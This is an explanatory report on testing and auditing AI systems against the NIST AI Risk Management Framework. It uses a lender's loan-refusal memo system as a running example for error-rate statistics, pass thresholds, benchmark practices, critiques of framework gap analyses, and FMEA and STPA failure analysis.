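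The test should measure whether the reasons in a draft match the real reasons for the refusal. It is easy to measure something else by accident. For example, a well-written draft can score high on writing quality even if the reason it gives is false. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and researchers have raised doubts about it for many published AI benchmarks.

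An indicator makes the property countable. The lender chooses as its indicator the share of refusal memos in which the draft gives at least one wrong main reason. It doesn't count complaints instead, although that would cost less, because most applicants can't tell when a reason is wrong.

For the test set, the lender draws 600 refused applications at random from the past year. Two senior underwriters agree on the real reasons for each refusal before they see the system's draft. The lender keeps these files from the staff who write the model's instructions. If those staff adjusted the instructions until the system did well on these 600 cases, the score would overstate its performance on new ones. NIST (2026) takes the same precaution in a testing programme it started in July, in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on data the developers have not seen.

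The scoring rule defines what counts as an error. The lender could have people compare each draft with the agreed reasons, or use another language model as the grader. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), automatic grading makes it possible to evaluate many results and treat different models consistently. However, an automatic grader can also make the same mistake repeatedly. If it misses one error in four and reports 12, there are really 16, and the error rate is 2.7% rather than 2.0%. The lender can estimate the share of errors missed by having people grade a sample of the same drafts, including some that the grader passed.

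### Twelve errors in 600 memos

Suppose people graded all 600 drafts and found a wrong reason in 12. The rate in the test is 12/600, or 2.0%. The true rate for all refusal memos could be higher or lower, since another 600 files might have produced eight errors or 17. The lender can express this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval, where p is the rate in the test, n is the number of memos and z is 1.96:

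(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 600, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%. If the lender repeated the test many times with fresh files, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly when errors are rare. If the test found no errors, that formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could still be above zero.

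The lender's limit for wrong reasons is "no more than 3%." The measured rate of 2.0% is below the limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Whether the system passes depends on which of these figures the lender compares with the limit, and the limit's wording doesn't specify one.

If the 3% limit applies to the measured rate, the system passes with up to 18 errors in 600 memos, but if it applies to the upper end of the interval, the system passes with no more than nine. The looser rule would pass a system with a true error rate of 4% about 12% of the time. The stricter rule would almost never pass that system, but it would reject one with a true rate of 2% about 76% of the time. The lender can reduce both problems with a larger test. With about 1,120 memos, a measured rate of 2.0% would bring the upper end below 3%.

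For a harm as serious as a false reason for refusing a loan, the stricter rule and the larger test seem worth the money. The lender has to choose the rule before it sees the results, because a manager who wants to launch the system will be much more inclined to rely on the measured rate afterward. An auditor also needs the choice in writing, since two competent auditors could otherwise reach opposite findings from the same 12 errors and the same limit.

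The policy should also state whether the 3% applies to drafts or to the letters that applicants receive. If the lender refuses 20,000 applications a year, a 2.0% error rate means 400 drafts with a wrong reason. If a separate trial shows that underwriters catch 30 of 40 such errors, about 100 letters, or 0.5% of the total, would still go out with a wrong reason. That estimate assumes underwriters are as careful in their routine work as they were in the trial.

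The 2.0% is also an average. NIST notes in the Playbook that classical measures average across test cases, and that looking for "pockets of failures" can make risk management more reliable. If eight of the 12 errors concern the 60 self-employed applicants in the test, the error rate for that group is 13%, compared with 0.7% for everyone else. The system could meet the 3% limit overall and still be unfit for self-employed applicants. The lender could stop using the system for them until it fixes the problem.

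After release, the lender checks 200 refusal memos a month and investigates if it finds nine or more errors. With a true error rate of 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once every four years. If a model update doubled the rate to 4%, the check would have only a 41% chance of catching it in any given month. To improve those odds, the lender could lower the threshold to seven errors and accept more false alarms, or check more memos. It should also rerun the original test whenever the supplier changes the model, because that test can find errors before applicants receive false reasons.

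### TEVV-Athlon and the case for flexible tests

In August 2026, NIST released AI 200-2, a draft of more detailed guidance on how to build such tests, and comments closed on 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method that applies to systems from statistical models to AI agents. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. In these stages, the organisation settles its objectives, decides what to measure and how, runs the tests, and works out what the results mean for its decisions.

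NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon. The organisation tests a system using Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. At the lender, the 600-memo test could be an Event, the grading software a Tool, and the accuracy of refusal reasons a Block. A second Event, such as the planted-error trial, could supply data on human oversight. The lender would consider the two results together at the last stage.

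The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers this a strength. He argues from his own experience that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. He also points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A supplier that trains its model to do well on a known test may raise the score without improving the model's performance for customers.

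Marks would ask four things before relying on a result: what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. These questions help the lender when its supplier sends an impressive benchmark report, because the report may be accurate and still contain nothing about refusal reasons.

Flexible methods make auditing harder. Two lenders could design different tests for similar systems and both report success, and a regulator would have no way to compare them. A lender could also choose an easy test. Marks accepts that auditors and regulators reasonably want evidence and consistency, but he does not want compliance departments to turn the framework into a checklist. The case for flexibility is strongest when an organisation is choosing what to test. Once the lender has chosen, it should fix the scoring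 rule and the threshold, because changing them after seeing the results would let it pass any test.

### The draft practices for benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which makes it easier to compare systems. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks that software runs and grades. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) sorts its practices into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

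According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether a benchmark measures the property directly or only by proxy. For the lender, a public test of financial knowledge would be a proxy, while its 600 memos are a direct test. Evaluators should also report uncertainty, avoid claims that go beyond what they tested, and take particular care with internet access, because a model could find the answers online. Smith reports that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers and work less well where a human is in the loop. The lender could therefore use an automated benchmark for the drafts, but would still need people for the planted-error trial.

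The most detailed objection among the published comments concerns reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve reliability metrics. The researchers ran each task five times, because the same agent often produces different outcomes under identical conditions. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and introduced technical faults. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may do better, but the lender can't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

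Repeated runs show whether errors recur in the same files. If the lender in the memo test runs each of the 600 files five times and finds 60 errors in 3,000 drafts, the rate is still 2.0%. The same 12 files may have failed every time, in which case the lender can look for what they have in common and fix it. If 60 different files failed once each, the lender can't predict which memo will be wrong next.

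Repeated runs can also mislead. Putting 3,000 drafts into the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 1.6% to 2.6%, which is below the 3% limit. But if the same 12 files failed every time, the lender has learned almost nothing more about how common such files are, and the original upper end of 3.5% is more accurate. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results. It highlights generalized linear mixed models, which can measure uncertainty more precisely if analysts specify them correctly, according to Executive Gov. Unlike the Wilson formula, these models can account for some files being harder than others.

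The Princeton University researchers made two more recommendations that would help auditors. They want evaluators to report how severe failures are, since an accuracy score counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database as one error each. They also want evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what a system did during a test. By analysing transcripts from a customer service benchmark, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. With transcripts, the lender's auditor could regrade a sample of drafts instead of trusting the final percentage.

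### Measures for general-purpose models

The lender's test is fairly simple because the memo system has one job, but the company that supplies the language model cannot list everything its customers might do with it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, raised this problem in response to an earlier NIST outline for a testing standard. It said that the inputs, outputs and risks of general-purpose AI are much harder to specify than those of a model that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The Forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose AI and for more involvement of specialists, such as virologists in tests of biological risk.

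It also asked NIST to distinguish models from systems. A supplier tests the language model, but the lender's system adds instructions, applicants' documents and an underwriter, so a good result for the model is weak evidence about the memos. The Forum also wanted NIST to separate testing that helps a company develop a product from testing that shows conformity with a standard. Developers can change a test whenever they learn something, but a conformity test has to stay the same long enough for different companies to take it. NIST's *Outline* had put specific testing methods in an appendix because they varied so much and some were immature.

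Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and colleagues adapted the AI RMF to these models in a separate University of California, Berkeley, profile, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems and Foundation Models*, first published in 2023. Under MEASURE 1.1, they recommend red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly, to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities. They also tell developers to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet, which is firmer than NIST's wording in MEASURE 3.2. An auditor could check whether the supplier keeps an updated record of these risks, although this would not show how large they are.

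For some dangerous capabilities, testing the model alone may not be enough. A model may answer difficult questions about biology without helping anyone do more than they could with a textbook. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds compared with existing alternatives, including tools that don't use AI. Evaluators can investigate this by measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to AI. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released in November 2026, is open for comment until 22 February.

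In a basic uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI. The lender could use this design to test whether the memo system helps underwriters find a hidden debt in a difficult file. Suppose 28 of 40 underwriters find the debt with the system and 20 of 40 find it without. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the system may have made no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 13 and 27 points, but few lenders have enough underwriters for a study of that size.

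## What analyses of the framework's text find missing

The lender has had to supply its own limits, pass rules and sample sizes at nearly every step, because NIST's text contains none. Several researchers have examined that text to find what else is missing. In a gap analysis, coders read a document line by line and record each passage that fails to deal with some risk. In a crosswalk, they match the passages of one framework with those of another and look for passages without a counterpart. Ideally, at least two coders work separately, so that researchers can measure how often they agree.

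Both methods give evidence about a document rather than the organisations that use it. A coder would find that GOVERN 1.6 covers inventories, even though the lender's own register lacked 14 systems. The lender's contract may also require 30 days' notice of a supplier's model updates, although NIST sets no notice period. Text analysis can help to show whether an auditor has a definite criterion to work from, but not whether companies that follow the framework have safer AI.

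### A security score for the AI RMF

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, quantify the omissions that matter for security. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents: the AI RMF, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Starting without a fixed list of threats, each researcher separately noted every recommendation that could weaken security or expose sensitive data if an organisation carried it out as written. The team dropped the notes it could not agree on. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection that prioritised the most serious concerns, and a reviewed concern was kept only if at least three of the experts accepted it.

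The researchers found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the AI RMF. They attributed 32 of the 78 to processes that NIST does not fully define, 20 to ambiguous wording, 16 to weak data protection and 10 to unenforceable controls. For example, NIST does not define "acceptable limits" or specify how often "regular tracking" should happen.

The researchers mostly agreed on what was a concern. For the AI RMF, their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But that figure covers only whether a concern was present. They settled differences over its probability and severity by discussion, so another team might rate the same concerns differently.

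The scores depend on those ratings. For each concern, the researchers multiplied a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) by an impact from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic):

risk score = probability × impact

The average for the AI RMF was 10.54 out of a possible 20. They also calculated what they call a compliance-security gap:

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns) × 100

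For the AI RMF, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* gives this gap as 69.23% in the abstract and 56.41% in the discussion. Neither figure matches the study's ratings, which put 49 of the 78 concerns in the top two bands. The figures for the other two documents have the same problem.

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Gap in the abstract or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
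| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.0% |

On the recalculated figures, the three documents are within three percentage points of each other, and the ranking almost vanishes.

A worse fault is that the formula counts only flaws, in both the numerator and the denominator. The abstract describes the gap as the share of risks that the framework leaves "unaddressed", but the researchers never counted the risks it does address. If NIST fixed all 29 of the medium and low concerns and changed nothing else, the gap would rise from 62.8% to 100%.

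Their index of exposure to attack is no more reliable. They multiply each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, then add up the results. This measures how unevenly the concerns fall across the causes. ALTAI gets the worst score, 0.51 against 0.29 for the AI RMF, mainly because 19 of ALTAI's 28 concerns have the same cause. A document with a thousand equally risky concerns, split evenly between four causes, would score 0.25 and look safer than either. The list of 78 concerns is more useful than the percentages because a reader can check each concern against NIST's wording.

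### When an omission is a defect

Madhavan and colleagues do not accuse NIST of failing at its own task, but they complain that organisations use general frameworks as security guides and assume that following them brings protection. On this view, whether an omission is a defect depends on what happens to an organisation that follows the text.

Many of the omissions leave a choice to the organisation. NIST does not specify when a component exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance, but the lender settled this for its memos by writing down a 3% limit. A number from NIST would have been wrong for most other users. The omission does harm if an organisation never makes the choice, and a coder can't tell from the text how often that happens.

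An omission is more serious when the recommended action itself creates a risk. To compare error rates between groups under MEASURE 2.11, the lender has to store applicants' ages and perhaps their ethnicity with the test results, so a data breach would expose more. The study lists the lack of guidance on handling such data as a concern. MEASURE 2.7 and 2.10 cover security and privacy, so a lender that followed all of Measure would at least examine this risk. But NIST lets users select subcategories, so a lender could choose 2.11 without the other two.

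The study illustrates its concerns with incidents including the Anthem data breach of 2015 and the theft of Clearview AI's client list in 2020. Both happened before NIST published the framework, so they are evidence that such harms occur but not that the framework failed to prevent them.

NIST has also started to cover AI security in a separate document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft appeared in December 2025, nearly five months after Madhavan and colleagues last revised their paper. Companies that want security guidance from NIST now have a better place to look, but those that read only the AI RMF would still miss it.

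### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

A crosswalk can reveal gaps that are hard to see in a single text, but it can also make different requirements look alike. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. Dhiman extracted the roles, controls, risk concepts and evidence requirements from each, matched them, and grouped them into eight domains so that a company could keep one set of controls and records for all three. Dhiman also warns that existing crosswalks are incomplete and sometimes misleading. They tend to obscure differences in legal force, what each document governs and what counts as a risk.

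Suppose the lender expands into the EU and wants to reuse its 600-memo test, which found wrong reasons in 2.0% of drafts. Under the AI Act, the memo system would probably be high-risk because it is meant to help assess creditworthiness, which is a listed purpose, and a lower error rate would not change that. Under the AI RMF, the lender measures the risk in context and compares it with its own limit. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would mainly check whether the lender has a working process for assessing such risks. The test report would be useful evidence for each of these questions, but it can't settle all three, even though a crosswalk might put them in one row called "risk assessment".

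The timing also differs. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the obligations for systems on that list apply from December 2027. Dhiman acknowledges that no long-term field study or controlled experiment has validated the combined scheme. Dhiman is also the sole author, so there is no second coder's reading to compare.

### A maturity model as the missing scale

A maturity model describes the stages an organisation goes through as it gets better at something. NIST has published maturity models for cybersecurity and privacy but not for the AI RMF, so a lender that has achieved 30 of the 72 subcategories can't tell whether it is doing well. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap with a questionnaire of 60 statements that together cover every subcategory.

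Each statement describes an action that someone could verify, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". The researchers avoided claims like "Our AI systems are fair". An evaluator scores each statement on a form with a column for evidence. An evaluator with less time can instead score each of the nine topics that the statements fall into, and the score should be higher when the organisation covers more of the topic's statements. Evaluators skip statements that do not yet apply, so the lender would not score its response to live incidents while a system is still in design.

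An organisation with several systems can score each one and combine the scores. Suppose the lender scores its 12 high-risk systems from 1 to 5 on the bias statement. Ten get a 5, while the memo system and the statistical credit score get a 1. The average is (10 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 12, or 4.3, which looks excellent even though nobody has checked for bias in the two systems that most affect who gets a loan. The lender should report the lowest score next to the average, or give more weight to systems that can do more harm.

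As with MEASURE 2.11, a lender that documents a serious bias well could still score highly on the questionnaire, which measures how well an organisation carries out risk management. The questionnaire therefore complements a test of the system but can't replace one.

Dotan and colleagues tried out the model with a convenience sample of startup leaders, investors and ethics experts, including members of the NIST team that developed the framework. They left case studies to later work. Nobody will know how much a score depends on the evaluator until two evaluators have separately scored the same company.

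### Thresholds, levels and evidence

The lack of thresholds draws the most direct criticism. *Affirmative safety* (2024) says that NIST does not specify an acceptable level of risk in any domain, and argues that a regulator should ideally review the evidence for high-risk systems. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing AI with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates instead of asking airlines to map their risks. A hospital can follow the whole AI RMF and still not know whether a system is safe enough to use.

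NIST's defence is that it wrote the framework for organisations of any size in any sector, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes. No single error limit could suit both a spam filter and a ventilator, which is a good reason to keep numerical limits out of the general framework, but not out of a document for one sector.

The absence of levels is easier to defend. Dotan and colleagues found that existing maturity models assume a particular order, such as writing policies before putting them into practice. One startup was already doing the work but worried that it would score badly because it had not written its policies down. A single official sequence of levels could push small companies to produce documents before they improve their systems. Dotan and colleagues' own model avoids a fixed order, which suggests that NIST could offer a scale without prescribing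 one. The US Treasury has done something similar for financial firms with its four stages of AI adoption.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises NIST, ISO and the EU for telling organisations to assess risk without telling them how. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) judged that the AI RMF has no layer of controls, is only partly grounded in evidence and depends heavily on the assessor. They chose the criteria and rated their own framework best, but their ratings of the AI RMF fit NIST's text.

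Their alternative shows what stricter evidence rules could look like. An assessor inspects items such as security scans and lists of software components, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility level for each known type of attack. The researchers applied this method to five open-source projects, then recalculated the results with selected controls set to 3. The overall index fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another, while the worst single risk stayed the same.

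The researchers had proved that, under their rules, stronger controls can never raise the feasibility of an attack. The fall is therefore evidence that the calculation works, not that attackers would have a harder time. The rules also guarantee the same result only when the scores are the same, and a person still assigns those scores. NIST could reply that such detailed rules would exclude many of its users, and that its 2026 drafts on testing offer methods instead. Those drafts help an organisation produce evidence but do not require it to keep any.

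### AI agents and the critical-infrastructure profile

Dhiman sees a widening gap between all three instruments and AI agents. If the lender let an agent request missing payslips, update the file and send the refusal letter, a limit on errors per memo would no longer be enough. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. One early mistake could also affect every later step.

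The AI RMF doesn't exclude agents, and GOVERN 3.2 on human oversight applies to them as much as to chatbots. But the general wording doesn't specify which actions need approval or how quickly a human must be able to intervene. NIST usually addresses such problems with a profile, and the next one may cover some agents.

In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe a planned profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Their examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails, and plant monitoring systems that someone watches for conditions outside the range where they have been shown to work. The profile would also cover fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually and visibly instead of collapsing. It would help operators explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

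These subjects suit definite criteria. A power company could require an agent to hand over control within two seconds of losing a sensor, and an auditor could disconnect the sensor and time the handover. However, the concept note is a plan and contains no such limits. Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" and ask readers to report gaps and ambiguities in existing guidance. NIST has set up a group of interested organisations to comment as the work proceeds. If the profile is another collection of suggestions, like the one for generative AI, operators will still have to write their own criteria.

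### The revision and draft 2.0

Politics, as well as technical criticism, has influenced the revision. In January 2025, the government rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, as Dhiman notes, but the framework remained in effect as voluntary guidance. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework.

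These removals would not add any of the missing thresholds or levels. In version 1.0, GOVERN 3 mentions workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. If NIST deleted an outcome, an auditor using the new text could no longer fault the lender for failing to meet it. The framework is voluntary, so the deletion would not change the lender's duties under US law, which forbids discrimination in lending.

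The Action Plan also prompted work on incident management, a practical gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes collecting evidence and dividing responsibility more clearly among a model's developers, deployers and users. The lender needs both when a supplier's update causes a run of false reasons for refusals and each company expects the other to have kept the records.

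After the September 2026 executive order on terminology, NIST retitled its AI topic page "Super intelligence". On 9 December, NIST announced draft 2.0 with an illustration that still names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The studies of missing content all used version 1.0, so someone would have to repeat the coding on the new text before applying their counts to it. Until NIST finishes the revision, a contract that refers only to "the NIST framework" is open to dispute, so the lender and its auditor should agree in writing which version they are using.

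## Failure-mode analysis and what trials on AI systems found

A coder can find a missing threshold in NIST's text, but not the ways a lender's memo system might fail. Safety engineers look for such failures directly, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part of a system or step of a process could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses they want to prevent and examine how people and machines control one another. NIST's Core mentions neither method, but under MAP 5.1 an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it identifies, and the lender could use an FMEA for that.

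### FMEA, step by step

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the standard procedure, with rating scales from the car industry. The analysts list everything the system has to do. For each function they write down the failure modes (the particular ways it could go wrong), then the effect and cause of each, and any existing control that might catch it. They rate the severity of the effect from 1 to 10 and the likelihood of the cause, called occurrence, in the same way. The third rating is for detection, and here a 10 means that the controls are least likely to notice the failure. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

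risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The detection scale is easy to get backwards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) printed it with 10 as the most likely to be detected. A team using that scale would rank failures lower for being hard to detect.

The lender's team analyses one function of its memo system, drafting the memo, and finds two failure modes.

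| | False reason | Missing income |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The draft gives a reason that played no part in the refusal | The draft leaves out the applicant's second job |
| Effect | The applicant gets a false reason | The decision comes a week late |
| Cause | The model fills a gap in the file | The model reads only the first payslip |
| Existing control | The underwriter compares the draft with the file | The underwriter checks total income |
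| Severity | 10 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 6 |
| Detection | 8 | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 160 | 180 |

Going by these numbers, the lender would deal with the late decisions first, although the other failure misleads applicants and breaks credit law.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

The ratings are ordinal, so only their order has meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. The team could number the top category 12 instead of 10 without changing the order. The false reason would then score 12 × 2 × 8, or 192, and overtake the missing income, even though neither failure had changed.

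The occurrence ratings aren't proportional to frequency, so the false reason's rarity doesn't justify the original ranking. On the lender's scale, the false reason's rating of 2 stands for about one memo in 10,000, and the missing income's 6 for about one in 200. The missing income is therefore about 50 times as common, but the formula treats it as only three times as common. Very different failures can also get the same score, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers. For example, a failure rated 10, 1 and 6 scores 60, as does one rated 2, 5 and 6.

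In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the risk priority number with action-priority tables in their joint handbook. A team looks up its combination of ratings to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. The tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The false reason gets a High priority and the missing income a Medium one. For a High priority, the team has to find an improvement or write down why the existing controls are good enough, and an auditor can check for either.

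The tables remove the multiplication, but the ratings still depend on judgment. If the lender's team had rated detection of the false reason as 6 instead of 8, the false reason would have dropped to Medium priority.

Some newer work on AI agents still uses multiplication. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to decide which failures of running agents need attention first, and multiplies severity by probability and exposure. It also sends failures at the top two severity levels to a human reviewer, so a severe failure isn't overlooked because its exposure score is low. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures partly by how easily someone could detect them before they do harm. A team that copied those ratings into an ordinary FMEA, which already scores detection separately, would count detection twice. Another good reason not to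 copy the ratings is that the paper calls them illustrative and does not present them as validated scores.

### STPA, from losses to causes

An FMEA works best when accidents begin with something breaking. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex software systems begin instead with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. STPA is meant for accidents of this kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out STPA's four steps, which the lender can apply to the same memo system.

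The analysts first name the losses they can't accept and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For the lender, one loss is that an applicant acts on a false reason, and the hazard is that someone signs a memo that hasn't had an effective check. The analysts then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that every memo needs an effective check before anyone signs it.

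Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The credit manager sets the underwriters' daily quota and sees a report from the system log. The underwriter reads the draft and can sign it, correct it or return it.

For each control action, the analysts then look for four kinds of unsafe behaviour:

- Someone fails to take the action. The underwriter leaves a false reason uncorrected.
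- Someone takes it when they shouldn't. The underwriter signs a draft with a false reason.
- Someone takes it too early, too late or out of order. The underwriter signs before the last payslip arrives.
- Someone stops too soon or carries on too long. The manager suspends the system after an incident but restarts it before anyone has found the cause.

Finally, they work out causal scenarios for each unsafe action. A competent underwriter might sign a false draft because the last fifty were fine and the underwriter has stopped reading them. The manager might not step in because the log records that the underwriter opened the payslip, so the report looks perfect. Nothing breaks in either scenario. Carlucci and colleagues' general name for the first is over-trust, and for the second, feedback that measures the wrong dimension.

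In the lender's FMEA, the underwriter's check appears only as a control with a detection rating. The team could have listed "underwriter stops reading" as a separate failure mode, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes over-reliance on automation and unclear escalation paths in its version of FMEA. But a team working through a software system's functions has little to remind it of these human and organizational failures, whereas STPA requires the team to draw the underwriter in the diagram.

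The omission matters because occurrence and detection affect each other. For example, a better model might cut false reasons from 4% of drafts to 1%. The underwriters would see fewer mistakes, and they might trust the model more and catch only 10% of the mistakes instead of 75%. The share of letters with a false reason would then fall only from 1.0% to 0.9%. In the FMEA, the team would lower the occurrence rating, leave the detection rating unchanged and conclude that the risk had dropped by much more.

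### From hazard lists to Measure and Govern

Testers can consider a test for each failure mode. To check for the missing income, the lender's testers should count omitted jobs. If few of the 600 applicants in their random sample had two jobs, the test could easily miss the problem, so they should add a separate set of applicants with two jobs.

The team then updates its ratings with the test results. It had guessed an occurrence rating of 2 for the false reason because nobody remembered seeing one, but the test found 12 in 600 memos, or one in 50, which is an 8 on the lender's scale. In the trial with planted errors, underwriters caught 30 of 40 false reasons, so the team lowers the detection rating from 8 to 5. The risk priority number rises from 160 to 400 (10 × 8 × 5), and the false reason now ranks first even under the flawed formula.

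The STPA results suggest measuring the share of planted errors caught instead. The credit manager sees only figures from the log, so the lender should repeat the planted-error trial regularly and add this share to the manager's report, so that the manager gets ongoing feedback.

For Govern, the most useful addition is a column for the owner of each failure mode. The lender's team may find that nobody owns "supplier changes the model without notice", because the credit department thought IT was watching for it and IT thought the purchasing department was. An auditor could report this as a gap under GOVERN 2.1, which covers documented roles, before any update has caused harm. A job title in the column doesn't show that the owner has the power to control the risk, so the auditor should also ask about that. For example, someone responsible for a late-stage check needs to be able to delay a launch.

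### An audit framework and two early studies

Raji and colleagues proposed this loop between analysis and testing in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), well before NIST published its framework. They designed an audit procedure for a company's own auditors, its third line, with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors begin an FMEA during mapping and use it to decide what to test. They estimate the likelihood of each failure from the test results, then update the FMEA. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

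Two invented clients of an invented consultancy illustrate the procedure. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The FMEA identified the possibility that the booth would fail people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, and the records for the training data showed that only 22% of the faces belonged to people over 46. The auditors could approve the booth once it was retrained on more varied faces and the smile trigger was made optional. The other client wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A missed case could end in a death and a false alarm could separate a family, so that audit might end with the project's cancellation.

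The examples show how an FMEA can lead to a decision, but not whether real auditors would find the important failures or whether managers would listen to them. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. They also left open how equal a system's performance should be across groups for a company to accept it. An FMEA can't set that limit, which is a matter of risk tolerance.

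For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it. Most participants welcomed the structure but also described obstacles. One product manager could not say whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. A researcher said that the likelihood of a future harm might be 10% or 90%, which makes an occurrence rating close to meaningless. Others doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions.

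These are first impressions from 30 people without expertise in safety engineering. Only two were engineers, although many were already somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA. The study is better evidence about the companies than about FMEA or STPA. If nobody knows who owns a dataset, a new form won't help until a manager decides who does.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image models. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each of three parts of the process, and three co-authors commented on the drafts.

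| Part of the process | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

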